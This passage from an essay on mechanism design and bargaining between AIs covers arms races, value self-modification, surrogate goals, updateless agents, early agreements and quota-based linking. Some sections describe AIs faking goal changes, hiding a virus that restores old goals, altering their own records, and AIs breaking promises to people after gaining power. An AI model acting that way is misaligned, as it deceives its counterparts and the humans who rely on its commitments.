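| **A builds nothing** | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.40, B 0.56 |
| **A builds the weapon** | A 0.56, B 0.40 | A 0.46, B 0.46 |

Each AI does better by building the weapon, whatever the other does, but if both build it, both end up worse off than if neither had. Inspection can't prevent this, because the weapons are real.

The commenter who proposed the rule replied that there would be no arms race, because the AIs would work out how a race would end, including its costs, and merge at once on those terms. In the example, both would skip the weapons and take 0.5 each. If only A could build a weapon, they could agree on 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B, which is better for both than the 0.56 and 0.40 they would get if A built it.

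This reply works if the AIs meet before they start building and know what each could build. But an AI's potential weapons are harder to inspect than its existing ones, and each AI would have a reason to exaggerate them. And if a merger rewards A for being able to build a weapon, A still has an incentive to acquire factories and research that have no other use.

Changing one's values can also work as a threat. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an AI might deter attacks by adding to its utility function a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, and then revealing it. Suppose A builds no weapon but changes itself so that it would get satisfaction worth 0.2 from fighting B. A now values war at 0.6, so B has to offer it 0.6, the same share that the weapon secured.

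However, the two kinds of threat have opposite effects on the chance of peace. A weapon makes war worse for B, which widens the range of deals that both AIs prefer to war. The wider range might allow peace where private information about strength had prevented it. A taste for revenge makes war better for A, which narrows the range. In this example, it leaves a single acceptable division, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If B makes the same change, each demands at least 0.6 of a prize worth 1, so they fight. Each gets 0.4 from the war, measured by its original values.

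### Surrogate goals

*Surrogate goals* are a proposed way to make threats less harmful. An AI gives itself an additional goal so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal instead of its original ones. Suppose a paperclip AI makes itself care as much about a useless crystal as about a million paperclips. A rival who would have threatened to destroy a million paperclips can now threaten to smash the crystal instead. If the rival carries out that threat, the AI loses nothing it originally valued.

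The AI has to give in to threats against the crystal exactly as often as it would have to threats against paperclips. If it gave in less often, the rival would go back to threatening paperclips. The rival therefore gets the same concessions as before and has no reason to object, unless smashing the crystal takes more resources than carrying out a threat against paperclips.

Miller and colleagues describe a related trick for dealing with agents that simply want to do harm. A paperclip AI that expects to meet such agents could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, increasing the total number of paperclips, as it originally wanted.

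Surrogate goals address only the damage from threats that someone carries out. They don't remove the incentive to build weapons or adopt tough values, because a threat against the surrogate goal wins the same concessions. They also don't reveal what either AI wants. In a merger, they would be most useful as protection in case the talks fail.

### What would it cost to give up a goal?

An AI that changes its values for a negotiation will still act on the new values afterwards. In the exchange example, suppose A has a separate unit of resources that it can turn into any mixture of x and y. By its original values, it would do best to make half a unit of each, worth 0.5. With its new weight of 0.8, it makes 0.8 of x and 0.2 of y, which is worth only 0.4 by the original values. A therefore gains 0.13 in the deal but loses 0.10 outside it. If A had more than about 1.3 units outside the deal, the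 change would no longer be worthwhile.

This loss does more to deter AIs from changing their values in ordinary trade than in mergers. Two AIs that hand everything to one successor keep nothing outside the deal, so A's gain of 0.13 already accounts for everything A loses by adopting its new weight.

A could also make a narrower change, adopting values that apply only while it is bargaining. *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) models people in a similar position, whose valuations shift during a negotiation. Such a change would do A little harm elsewhere, but inspectors could recognise it more easily, because a goal that applies only in negotiations has no other obvious purpose. The changes that are hardest to detect are therefore likely to be the ones that harm A most.

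An AI's new values may also lead to outcomes that its old ones would have opposed. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that each adopt an equal mix of both goals. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, under the mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The original paperclip AI has agreed to both changes and now opposes paperclips. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that its original values would reject, but its partner would then have had less reason to trust it.

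An AI would do best to pretend to change its goals, or to change them and later switch back. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could hide a virus that restores its old goals after the deal. Rivals would have to search for such a virus. So would the changed AI, because it no longer wants its old goals back. The virus would be less useful in a merger, because the successor controls the resources and both AIs can check the successor's code.

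When survival is at stake, the loss may not deter an AI from changing its values. An earlier draft of the paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), considers many AIs with identical technology that compete for scarce resources, fail to coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each gains an advantage by giving more weight to goals that make others treat it well. The draft concludes that the survivors would give up almost everything they originally cared about. Two rivals dividing a galaxy don't meet these conditions, but the exchange example has a milder version of this problem, since both AIs do worse by their original values if both push their weights towards 1.

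### Checking an AI's history

B could inspect A's past as well as its present, and offer terms based on the values A had before it changed. In the exchange example, B would insist that each AI get half of each good. A now wants more x, so they might trade further. But the equal division was efficient by A's original values, so any later trade that benefits B must leave A worse off by those values. A could foresee this before changing, so it would have no reason to change.

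It is difficult to find out what A's original values were. A could alter its own records, and Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that suspects its past self of giving it false memories. They also point out that behaviour reveals values, and that an AI spread across light-years would find it hard to hide them. B might therefore have independent evidence of how A behaved long ago. That evidence would show large changes more clearly than small ones, and a change in a weight from 0.5 to 0.55 could be too small to notice.

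Checking A's earlier values also doesn't help B if A was tough from the start. A developer that expected its AI to bargain with rivals could train it with a weight of 0.8, leaving no earlier version to examine. B would then have to find out what the developer wanted. And B can't treat every change as a trick, since an AI may revise its goals for reasons unrelated to bargaining.

### Refusing to reward tough values

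B could also adopt a policy of never rewarding unfair demands. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, another online post, proposes that an agent should accept less than a fair outcome only if its opponent also gets less than a fair outcome, which rules out giving in to blackmail.

In the game of splitting $100, suppose B considers $50 each to be fair and A has changed itself to demand $80. If B accepts with a probability of 62%, A expects $49.60, slightly less than the $50 it would have got without changing. B expects $12.40 instead of the $20 it would get by always accepting, so B loses $7.60 on average by using this policy if A has already changed. B gains from the policy only if A learns of it or predicts it before changing.

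The policy loses fewer deals when two AIs honestly disagree by a small amount. If A thinks $55 is fair, B can accept with 90% probability, so only a tenth of their deals fail. But B has to know what is fair, which in a merger depends on the AIs' original values and strength. It also has to tell a threat from an ordinary price. Miller and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by comparing the demand for $80 with a reasonable request for $50, and with a barista who won't sell a coffee for less than $3.95.

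A could adopt a matching policy of never giving in to a rival that refuses its demands. If both AIs commit to such a policy before learning what the other has done, they may get nothing. If one can show its commitment first, the other does better to adapt, so the AIs could end up racing to commit.

### Settling before anyone can change

The AIs could avoid these problems by agreeing on terms, or at least recording their values, before either has a reason to change. Developers who know their competitors might arrange this. Two AIs from different galaxies would find it much harder, because each could have changed long before it detected the other. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI which quickly became dominant on Earth might still infer that it would one day meet equals elsewhere. It could prepare without knowing anything about them. In the exchange example, a higher weight on what A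 already owns improves A's terms whatever B wants.

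## Does it help to agree before each AI knows its own position?

Erika and Peter can't trade efficiently without a subsidy because each already knows what the piano is worth to them when they decide whether to take part. If they had to decide before either had seen the piano, they could agree to a mechanism that always gives it to whoever values it more, and no outsider would have to pay. Two AIs that settled the terms of a merger before learning their own types could also agree to an efficient mechanism without a subsidy.

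### Paying for the average effect

Peter can't pay his Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge to Erika, because she would inflate her report to increase it. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979) solved this problem by charging each party for the effect of its report, averaged over the values the other might have. Peter's charge then depends only on his own report, so Erika can receive it without influencing its size.

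Their general formula works as follows when both values are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

1. *Charge Peter for his report.* If he reports b, he gets the piano whenever Erika's value is below b. This costs her b²/2 on average, so he pays her b²/2.

2. *Reward Erika for hers.* If she reports s, Peter gets the piano whenever his value is above s. This is worth (1 − s²)/2 to him on average, so he pays her that as well.

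3. *Share the gain.* A fixed sum that doesn't depend on the reports can move money from one side to the other. If Erika returns 1/4 to Peter, they do equally well on average. In total, Peter pays 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2, whether or not he gets the piano.

Suppose Peter's value is b but he reports r. He gets the piano with probability r and his report costs him r²/2, so he expects br − r²/2, apart from amounts he can't influence. This is largest when r = b. If Erika's value is s and she reports r, she keeps the piano with probability r and receives (1 − r²)/2 for her report. Her total, sr + (1 − r²)/2, is largest when r = s. So both report honestly, the piano always goes to whoever values it more, and the budget balances.

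Honesty is best only on average, because the charges are correct only if the other party is honest and both know the probabilities. The formula also requires that neither party can infer anything about the other's value from its own. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this condition very restrictive.

### Who would refuse afterwards?

Before learning their values, Erika and Peter each expect to gain 1/12, or half of the 1/6 that efficient trade creates. Once they know their values, Erika expects (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12 and Peter expects b²/2 − 1/12.

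| Own value | Erika's expected gain | Peter's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.417 | −0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.198 | −0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0.75 | −0.052 | 0.198 |
| 1 | −0.083 | 0.417 |

Erika would refuse if her value were above 0.59, and Peter would refuse if his were below 0.41. About 41% of the possible types on each side would therefore refuse, leaving only a 35% chance that both would want to take part. The worst-off type on each side loses 1/12.

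Changing the fixed sum doesn't solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the expected gains of the two worst types add up to −1/6 in every efficient mechanism with a balanced budget. If Peter paid Erika another 1/12, she would never refuse, but he would refuse 58% of the time, and his expected gain before learning his value would be zero.

The impossibility therefore depends on when the parties consent. Agreeing before they learn their values adds only 0.013 each on average, less than the table might suggest, because they can still trade if they wait. The best voluntary mechanism after they learn their values gives each of them 0.070 on average.

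Early consent also works when the private information is about strength. In the earlier example where each side lost 0.1 of the prize by going to war, a strong AI refused an equal split. Before learning its strength, each AI expects only 0.40 from war, so both would accept the split. They would get 0.5 each, compared with an average of 0.475 from the best deal available once they know their strength.

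Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied contracts more generally and found that parties who choose a mechanism before learning their private information can achieve an *incentive-efficient* result. This means that no other mechanism that respects their incentives would be better for everyone. Parties who wait may achieve less, because they give away information while bargaining over the mechanism. Crawford also found at least one set of rules for choosing a mechanism under which parties who wait can do as well as those who choose early. In the piano example, though, no such rules could produce fully efficient trade while leaving either party free to walk away.

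### Limiting the losses

Even a party that is glad to take part can lose once both values are revealed. Suppose the piano is worth 0.4 to Erika and 0.6 to Peter. Knowing only their own value, each expects to gain about 0.097. Under the mechanism, Erika then sells the piano for 0.35 and loses 0.05. If both values were close to 1 and Peter's were slightly higher, she would give up a piano worth nearly 1 to her for about 0.25.

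In a companion chapter, d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, give an example in which two players create a total gain of 40, but one of them ends up with −13 and the other with 53. They also describe a gentler set of payments, which give a player

½ × (the actual total gain + the total expected from that player's type − the total expected from the other player's type).

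In their example, the players would then get 1.5 and 38.5. For Erika and Peter, these payments leave every figure in the table above unchanged but reduce the most Erika can lose from 3/4 to 1/4, which is also the most Peter can lose. *Ex-post max-min fairness of generalized AGV mechanisms* takes this idea further by computing the payments that make the smallest final payoff as large as possible on average.

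With the gentler payments, nobody ever loses if the two expected totals never differ by more than the actual gain. This always holds if the largest possible gain is at most twice the smallest. Suppose two AIs know that a merger would save them between 10 and 20 units of energy, whatever their types, and that each AI's fallback depends only on its own type. They could merge efficiently without agreeing early, because neither would want to leave at any stage. The piano example fails this test because the gain can be zero.

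### Before training or reflection

An AI that already knows its goals and strength can't go back to a time when it didn't. Someone might make an agreement earlier, either before training begins or before the AIs have worked out what they want.

Before training, two developers could agree on how their AIs will share resources. Neither would know exactly what values its AI would acquire or how capable it would be. But each developer would already have private information about its own aims, computing power and research progress, so agreeing this early would help only with what neither of them knew yet.

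The most detailed case for early agreements is Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), although its parties are states, groups and people rather than AIs. It considers deals that parties can make only before or early in an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI advances extremely quickly.

In its main example, the United States and China compete for a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side values resources logarithmically, so going from 1 unit to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 10,000. At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal can therefore satisfy both with 200 units, which leaves 9,800 to share. The amount left over shrinks as the odds become less even.

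| Favourite's chance of winning | Share of resources left over |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Waiting makes the surplus smaller on average. If both sides reason well, their best forecast of tomorrow's odds is today's odds, so they expect no shift for or against the favourite on average. But a shift away from even odds shrinks the surplus more than an equal shift towards them increases it. The favourite may still want to wait, because its bargaining position is likely to improve. The other side can offer it a larger share to settle now, because there is more surplus to divide.

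This argument differs from d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's because both sides in the example know the same odds. They can find some deal until one of them is certain to win, but agreeing early insures them against losing almost everything. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally wouldn't need this insurance, but it could still benefit from agreeing before it had private information to hide.

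Forethought also discusses deals about values that people haven't settled yet. For example, Ava might care much more about having resources if objective moral facts exist, while Ben cares equally either way. They could agree that Ava gets more if a trusted AI later concludes that such facts exist, and Ben gets more otherwise.

AIs that had not finished reflecting could make a similar deal. Suppose A controls a star cluster, and A and B each expect to value it, after reflection, at anywhere from 0 to 100 units of energy. With D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments, each would gain 8.3 units from the deal on average. If A then valued the cluster at 90 units, it would expect to lose 7.8 units.

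A might regret the deal because it was unlucky, or because it realises that its earlier reasoning was wrong. Forethought's main worry about early deals is the second kind of regret. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth, and most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. Forethought suggests that parties could let a future AI model cancel an unwise deal, or limit the deal to perhaps 10% of each party's future resources.

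A cancellation clause is risky when the parties have private information. If A could cancel by claiming that reflection had changed its mind, it would in effect have the right to refuse after learning its type, and the impossibility theorem would apply again. To prevent this, the clause would have to depend on evidence that A couldn't fake. Limiting how much the deal covers avoids this problem, but a deal covering a tenth of the AIs' resources would give up most of the gains from merging.

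### Acting as if they had agreed earlier

AIs that meet only after learning their positions might still be able to act as if they had agreed beforehand. An *updateless* agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation. Wei Dai proposed this approach to decision theory on LessWrong in 2009.

A standard thought experiment shows why agreeing early might be attractive. A reliable forecaster tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the forecaster asks an AI for $100. If it lands tails, the forecaster gives the AI $10,000, but only if the forecaster predicts that the AI would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the AI only loses money by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

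A seller who values the piano at 0.9 is in a similar position to the AI that sees heads. She expects to lose 0.078 by joining the efficient mechanism. But if every type of seller and buyer joins, sellers gain 0.083 on average instead of 0.070.

Both parties have to be updateless for this to work. If only Erika is, the mechanism must ensure that even the least eager type of Peter doesn't lose. Her worst type must then lose at least 1/6, so her average gain is zero or less. She would do better in the ordinary split-the-difference game, so she should reject an efficient deal with a Peter who isn't updateless.

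It is also unclear how far back an updateless AI should go. Suppose A now has an 80% chance of winning a war. It might have put its chance at 75% before its latest weapons test, and at 50% before it built its fleet. A deal based on the 75% estimate might be a 75-25 split, and one based on the 50% estimate an equal split. A would favour the later estimate and B the earlier one, so they would argue about which estimate to use instead of the terms of the deal.

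The problem is worse if the private information is about values. If A has secretly surveyed a star cluster and found a lot of iron, it can ask what it would have agreed to before the survey, because it wanted paperclips then too. But if its secret is that it wants paperclips rather than thumbtacks, there may be no earlier version of A that had any goals. An imaginary A that might have wanted either would give thumbtacks some weight, but the actual A has no obvious reason to care what the imaginary one would have chosen.

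The AIs also may not share a standpoint. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning a war from A's standpoint, but each side has a 50% chance from B's. If each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, A demands 0.65 of the prize and B demands 0.40. They can't agree because these demands add up to more than the whole prize.

An AI that isn't already updateless when it learns that it is strong has no reason to become updateless, because it would only be giving up its advantage. B would therefore need evidence that A was updateless before A learned its strength. If B could inspect A well enough to establish that, it might also be able to read A's type, and the AIs might not need to rely on honest reports.

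### Keeping the loser in the deal

An early agreement is useful only if it still binds a party that later finds out it has lost. To ensure this, each AI could hand over a deposit in advance and forfeit it if it leaves. In the piano example, a deposit of 1/12 is enough to keep every type in the deal after it learns its own value. With the gentler payments, a deposit of 1/4 is enough even after both values become public. For a star cluster worth up to 100 units of energy, these deposits would be 8.3 and 25 units. The AIs would need to put the deposits where neither could take them back.

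Even if neither AI could leave the deal on its own, both might later agree to change the terms. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) give an example of an incentive-efficient rule that everyone may want to reject once they know their types. They call a rule *durable* if it can withstand proposals to replace it. A lock that opens only when both AIs use their keys would protect the original deal only if the deal was durable.

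Time limits can also undo much of the benefit of agreeing early. If one AI is much stronger when a deal expires, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the AIs might race to gain that advantage before then. On the other hand, Forethought notes that the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made countries more willing to sign.

A young AI may be unable to bind its later self to an agreement. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers an AI that promises people a share of the universe if they let it become superintelligent. The AI might be sincere but wrong about how it will think when it matures. The essay cautiously compares this to adults who don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. People also couldn't tell an AI that would keep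 its promise from one that wouldn't.

The essay is more optimistic about promises between two superintelligences, because each could read the other's mind well enough to verify them. But this ability may arrive too late for an early agreement. While the AIs are immature, they know less about their eventual positions but are also less able to verify each other's promises. By the time they can, each may already know whether it would lose from the deal.

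The AIs could avoid some of these problems by handing over control before they learn their types. For example, if they merged before reflecting on their values, the successor could reflect for both of them and divide the resources accordingly. Neither original AI could later leave or lie about its conclusions. But they would have to tell the successor how to reflect on each set of values, and an AI that already suspected where its reflection would lead could try to influence those instructions.

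## Do correlated information, many issues or non-linear preferences help?

Two AIs that already know their types can't go back and agree earlier, but the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem may still not apply to them. The theorem assumes that neither party's value gives any clue about the other's, that they bargain over a single item, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to each party however much money it has. Economists have found efficient mechanisms for some cases where one of these assumptions is false.

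### A bet on the rival's type

If an AI's type is correlated with its rival's, the mechanism can punish lies with a side bet. Suppose there are two types, and each AI thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival has the same type as itself. Each AI must accept a bet in which it wins 1 if the two reported types match and loses 4 if they don't.

- An honest AI's report matches 80% of the time, so it expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.
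- A liar's report matches only 20% of the time, so it expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3.

An honest AI breaks even on the bet on average, so no type has a reason to refuse it. If an AI could gain more than 3 by lying, larger stakes can still deter it. The mechanism therefore no longer has to leave the AIs an informational rent.

This idea comes from auctions, where Crémer and McLean first used it in 1985. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), they worked out when a seller can earn as much on average as if he knew every bidder's value. McAfee and Reny extended the result to a large class of other problems in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (1992), and found exactly when a mechanism can make informational rents arbitrarily small.

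In an invented example of a merger, A controls a star cluster that is worth 0 or 90 units of energy to A and 10 or 100 to B. The successor should use the cluster for B's goal unless A values it at 90 and B at 10. If the four combinations are equally likely, an efficient deal creates 30 units on average, but the two AIs must receive an average of 45 between them to have reason to report their values honestly, so an outsider would have to add 15.

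Now suppose the values are correlated, so that 80% of the time they are both low or both high. If B pays the midpoint of the two reported values whenever it gets the cluster, an A with a value of 0 expects 14 units if it is honest and 19 if it claims 90. To cancel the gain of 5 from lying, the deal can include a bet that pays A 1.7 units if the reports are both low or both high and costs it 6.7 otherwise. The deal is then efficient.

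### Who takes the other side of the bet?

A and B can't simply bet against each other. If B pays A 1 when the reports match and A pays B 4 when they don't, A has a reason to be honest, but B now wants the reports to differ and would gain 3 on average by lying. An outsider could take both bets and break even on average, but would sometimes have to pay both AIs.

The AIs can sometimes reach the efficient deal without an outsider. In the cluster example, B could pay 10 if both values are low, 90 if both are high, and 50 if A's is low and B's is high. If there is an 80% chance that the values match, an A with a value of 0 expects 18 units whether it lies or not, and so does a B with a value of 100. An A with a high value and a B with a low one can't gain by lying either. But if the chance of a match is below 80%, no set of payments between the two AIs, however large, can secure the efficient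 deal while giving both AIs reason to take part and be honest.

Correlation alone doesn't guarantee an efficient deal when two parties have to balance their own budget. But McAfee and Reny proved that two bargainers can trade efficiently if a high value for one makes high values for the other more likely and the probabilities satisfy a condition on their hazard rate. The hazard rate measures how likely a value is to be at a particular point, given that it is not below that point.

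### Very large stakes

Weak correlation requires very large bets. If the types match with probability 0.51, an honest AI breaks even on a bet that gains 1 or loses 1.04, but a liar loses only 0.04 on average. For a liar to lose 3 on average, as in the first example, the bet has to gain 73.5 or lose 76.5. The table shows the bets that would stop lies in the cluster example if an outsider took the other side.

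| Chance that the types match | Gain from the lie | Bet pays on a match | Bet costs on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 51% | 19.5 | 478 | 497 |

In the last row, each AI risks 497 units in a deal over a cluster worth at most 100, and an honest AI loses the bet 49% of the time. An AI with fewer than 497 units couldn't cover the loss, and an AI with diminishing returns would dislike the gamble even if it could cover it. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a result by Robert that full extraction fails if the bidders have limited liability or are risk-averse.

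The AIs also have to agree almost exactly on the probabilities. Suppose the mechanism assumes a 51% chance of a match, but A, whose value is 90, thinks the chance is 50.5%. A then expects to gain about 2.5 units from the deal and lose about 4.9 on the bet, so it refuses.

A further problem arises if two possible versions of A have different values but the same beliefs about B. Suppose one values the cluster at 0, the other values it at 90, and both think there is a 60% chance that B's value is high. Any bet on B's report is worth the same to both, so no bet can tell them apart. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that Crémer and McLean's result depends on ruling such cases out. If a set of probability distributions includes one such case and every mixture of the distributions in the set, full extraction typically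 fails.

### Leaving after a lost bet

A bet deters lying only if the loser has to pay. In the example with an 80% chance of a match, suppose either AI can cancel the whole deal after seeing the reports. A's value is 0, but it claims 90. If B's value is 100, A sells the cluster for 95 units and also wins 1.7 on the bet. If B's value is 10, the reports don't match and A owes 6.7, but it cancels the deal and pays nothing. A now expects 19.3 units from lying and 14 from honesty. The bet has made lying slightly more attractive, because A can keep its winnings and avoid its losses.

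Compte and Jehiel (2009), in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, prove that this problem is general. Their parties bargain over a prize of known size, and each privately knows its own fallback. If private information is dispersed, each party can veto the deal at the end, and nobody subsidises it, some inefficiency is inevitable whatever the correlation. The result can't apply when war is so destructive that every type would accept the same fixed split, because the AIs then don't need to report anything. Neither AI would veto the prices of 10, 50 and 90 in the cluster example either, because neither ever loses at those prices, but that example has only two widely separated types on each side.

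*On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, also by Compte and Jehiel, points out that parties often keep the right to leave after signing a contract, as most employees do. Two AIs could probably go back to war at any time before they handed over control, so they would need to settle the bet after the handover, for example by having the successor give less weight to the loser's goal. This limits the stakes, because an AI can't lose more than its whole share of the successor.

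### Would similar AIs have correlated types?

None of this work is about AI, but applied to AIs, its definition of correlation requires that an AI learn something about its rival by learning its own type. Two AIs that know they were trained on the same text might each conclude that the other probably likes symmetrical structures. That knowledge makes each more predictable to the other, but it doesn't make their types correlated, because each would make the same prediction whatever its own type was.

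The types would be correlated if the training had effects that neither AI could predict. If A found that it unexpectedly liked iron-rich clusters, it might infer that the same training had made B like them too. Private information about strength could be correlated in a similar way. If both AIs had copied the same weapon design and A's secret test failed, A would have reason to think that B's weapon didn't work either.

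Correlation is therefore most plausible between AIs from the same industry. It is less plausible between AIs from different galaxies, though even they might have surveyed the same star cluster, so each could estimate what the other thought it was worth. But designing the mechanism requires knowing how strong the correlation is, and two AIs that meet once have no record of earlier pairs from which to estimate it. If the correlation is too weak, the stakes become impractically large.

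### Rationing claims

Because a merger would settle many issues, the AIs could discourage lies without using bets. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proposes limiting how often each party can make each claim. A party that exaggerates on one issue then has fewer strong claims left for the others.

The earlier example, in which A gained by understating how much it liked the compromise between two rival successors, shows how this works. Suppose there are many such issues, and on each one the compromise is worth 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8 to each AI. These values are equally likely and independent. As before, the rule selects the compromise if the two reports add up to more than 1, and otherwise flips a coin, which is worth 0.5 to each AI. The table shows A's expected value from each claim on a single issue if B is honest.

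| True value to A | Claims 0.1 | Claims 0.4 | Claims 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.367 | 0.233 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.700 |

If A values the compromise at 0.4, it gains 0.033 by claiming 0.1. If both AIs tell this lie, the rule selects the compromise only when both value it at 0.8, and they get 60% of the possible gain over a coin flip.

Now suppose there are 3,000 issues, and each AI must make each of the three claims exactly 1,000 times. If A claims 0.1 on an issue worth 0.4, it has one fewer 0.1 to use elsewhere, so it may have to claim 0.4 on an issue worth 0.1. The first false claim gains A 0.033 and the second loses it 0.133, leaving A 0.1 worse off overall. A does best to rank the issues by value and claim 0.8 for the top third, 0.4 for the middle third and 0.1 for the rest.

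Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for almost any problem of this kind, provided the rule the parties want to carry out is efficient *ex ante*. This means that no other rule would give one party more on average, before anyone knows the types, without giving another party less. Suppose A could gain by swapping its claims on two issues. B wouldn't notice a difference, because A would still make each claim as often as before. So a rule with the swap built in would be better for A and no worse for B, which means the original rule wasn't efficient.

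The mechanism needs no payments and no common scale for the AIs' utilities. With enough issues, every equilibrium gives the parties close to their intended payoffs, so the mechanism also avoids the split-the-difference game's problem of multiple equilibria. A party that is as honest as the quotas allow can secure close to its intended payoff whatever its rival does.

Jackson and Sonnenschein also apply their method to a version of the piano problem. The seller's value is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, the buyer's is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and they would like to trade at the average of the two whenever the buyer's value is higher. Neither would be honest about a single piano. But if they have to claim each possible value for a fifth of the pianos, the share that goes to whoever values them more approaches 100% as the number of pianos grows.

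### Lies that the quotas force

Even an honest AI has to lie when its true values don't match the quotas. With three issues and one claim each of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, an AI with values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 has to misreport at least one. If it claims 0.1 on one of the issues worth 0.8 and is honest about the rest, its expected total is 1.67. If it instead misreports two, claiming 0.4 on the same 0.8 issue and 0.1 on the one worth 0.4, its expected total rises to 1.80.

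Jackson and Sonnenschein overlooked lies of this sort. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gives a similar example with three types and corrects the theorem. With three types, a party may tell up to twice as many lies as the quotas require, and with more types the multiple is larger. The share of lies still falls to zero as the number of issues grows, so the main result holds.

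The share of issues that each AI misreports falls slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of issues. In the compromise example, the share would be about 14% with 30 issues and 1.4% with 3,000.

Even two issues can help, however. In an extended version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) consider two voters who face two yes-or-no decisions and care either strongly or mildly about each. In separate votes, a coin flip settles every disagreement, so a voter who cares less than the other wins half the time. If each voter must instead label one decision as important and the other as unimportant, the voter who cares less wins only a quarter of the time.

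The cap of 100 points in the original cluster example was a crude quota, but A could still gain by shifting points from a cluster it knew B hardly wanted to one that B did want. Quotas work only if A expects roughly the same claims from B on every issue. If A can predict where B will make strong claims, it can save its own for the issues where they will affect the outcome.

### Quotas and the right to refuse

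Linking works better than betting when the parties have a veto. An AI may be unlucky and do worse under the agreement than without it, as when a seller happens to value nearly all of her pianos highly. Jackson and Sonnenschein let the parties see the full set of decisions and then accept or reject them all together. As long as the intended rule leaves each party better off on average than its fallback, the chance of a rejection approaches zero as the number of issues grows.

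The parties can't have a separate veto on each issue, though, because a party could then lie selectively and reject only the decisions that went badly for it. Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest loosening the quotas slightly, which allows nearly every decision to satisfy both parties.

A merger is naturally an all-or-nothing choice, so this condition suits two AIs that hand over everything at once. It would be harder to satisfy if they merged gradually. Caro Burnett and Carrasco, in *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, study two parties who make a series of joint decisions without payments and can leave at any stage. They find that the result falls short of efficiency by at least some fixed amount, however patient the parties are.

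### Do two AIs' goals divide into separate issues?

Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem requires many issues to decide, which two AIs dividing a galaxy would have. It also requires that the parties' values be independent from one issue to the next, that each party's total utility be the sum of its utilities on the separate issues, and that everyone know how often each value occurs.

Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose A's only secret is how much it likes iron, and a million star clusters all contain some. A's values for the clusters then rise and fall together, so A has only one piece of private information, repeated a million times. If A likes iron more than was assumed when the quotas were set, it has to understate its value for most of the clusters. The method would work better if A's private information came from a million separate surveys, each revealing something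 unexpected about one cluster.

The AIs' utilities may also not add up across issues. If a supply of metal is useless without a supply of energy, A can't say what either is worth until it knows whether it will get the other. Figueroa and Skreta showed that complementary assets can make an efficient deal easier when each party owns one. Quotas, however, require issues that don't affect one another. Diminishing returns cause a similar difficulty, because the value of the thousandth cluster depends on how many of the other 999 an AI has received. An AI that values every extra paperclip equally would not have this second problem.

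To set the quotas, the AIs need to know how often each of them has a strong preference. A human negotiator can draw on experience with other people, but there may be no other AIs like A to learn from. An AI might also try to influence the quotas by claiming to have strong preferences on an unusual number of issues, and no quota limits that claim.

Linking also doesn't reveal how strong an AI is. A has a single probability of winning a war, not thousands of independent ones, so a quota on claims doesn't stop a weak A from pretending to be strong. At best, linking could help two AIs that agree on their odds find an efficient way to combine their goals.

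### When money is worth more to the owner

In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2023) find that efficient trade without a subsidy is sometimes possible when the value of an extra dollar depends on how rich Peter is and whether he has the piano. It is possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, if wealth has a large enough effect on what they would pay, or if their private information doesn't affect their utility too much.

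Garratt and Pycia (2015), an earlier draft, gives a simple example that can be applied to two AIs, A and B. A has a star cluster and 60 units of energy, and B has 40 units. A unit of energy is worth 1 to an AI without the cluster and 1 + θ to an AI with it. Each AI privately knows its own θ, which is between 0 and 1.

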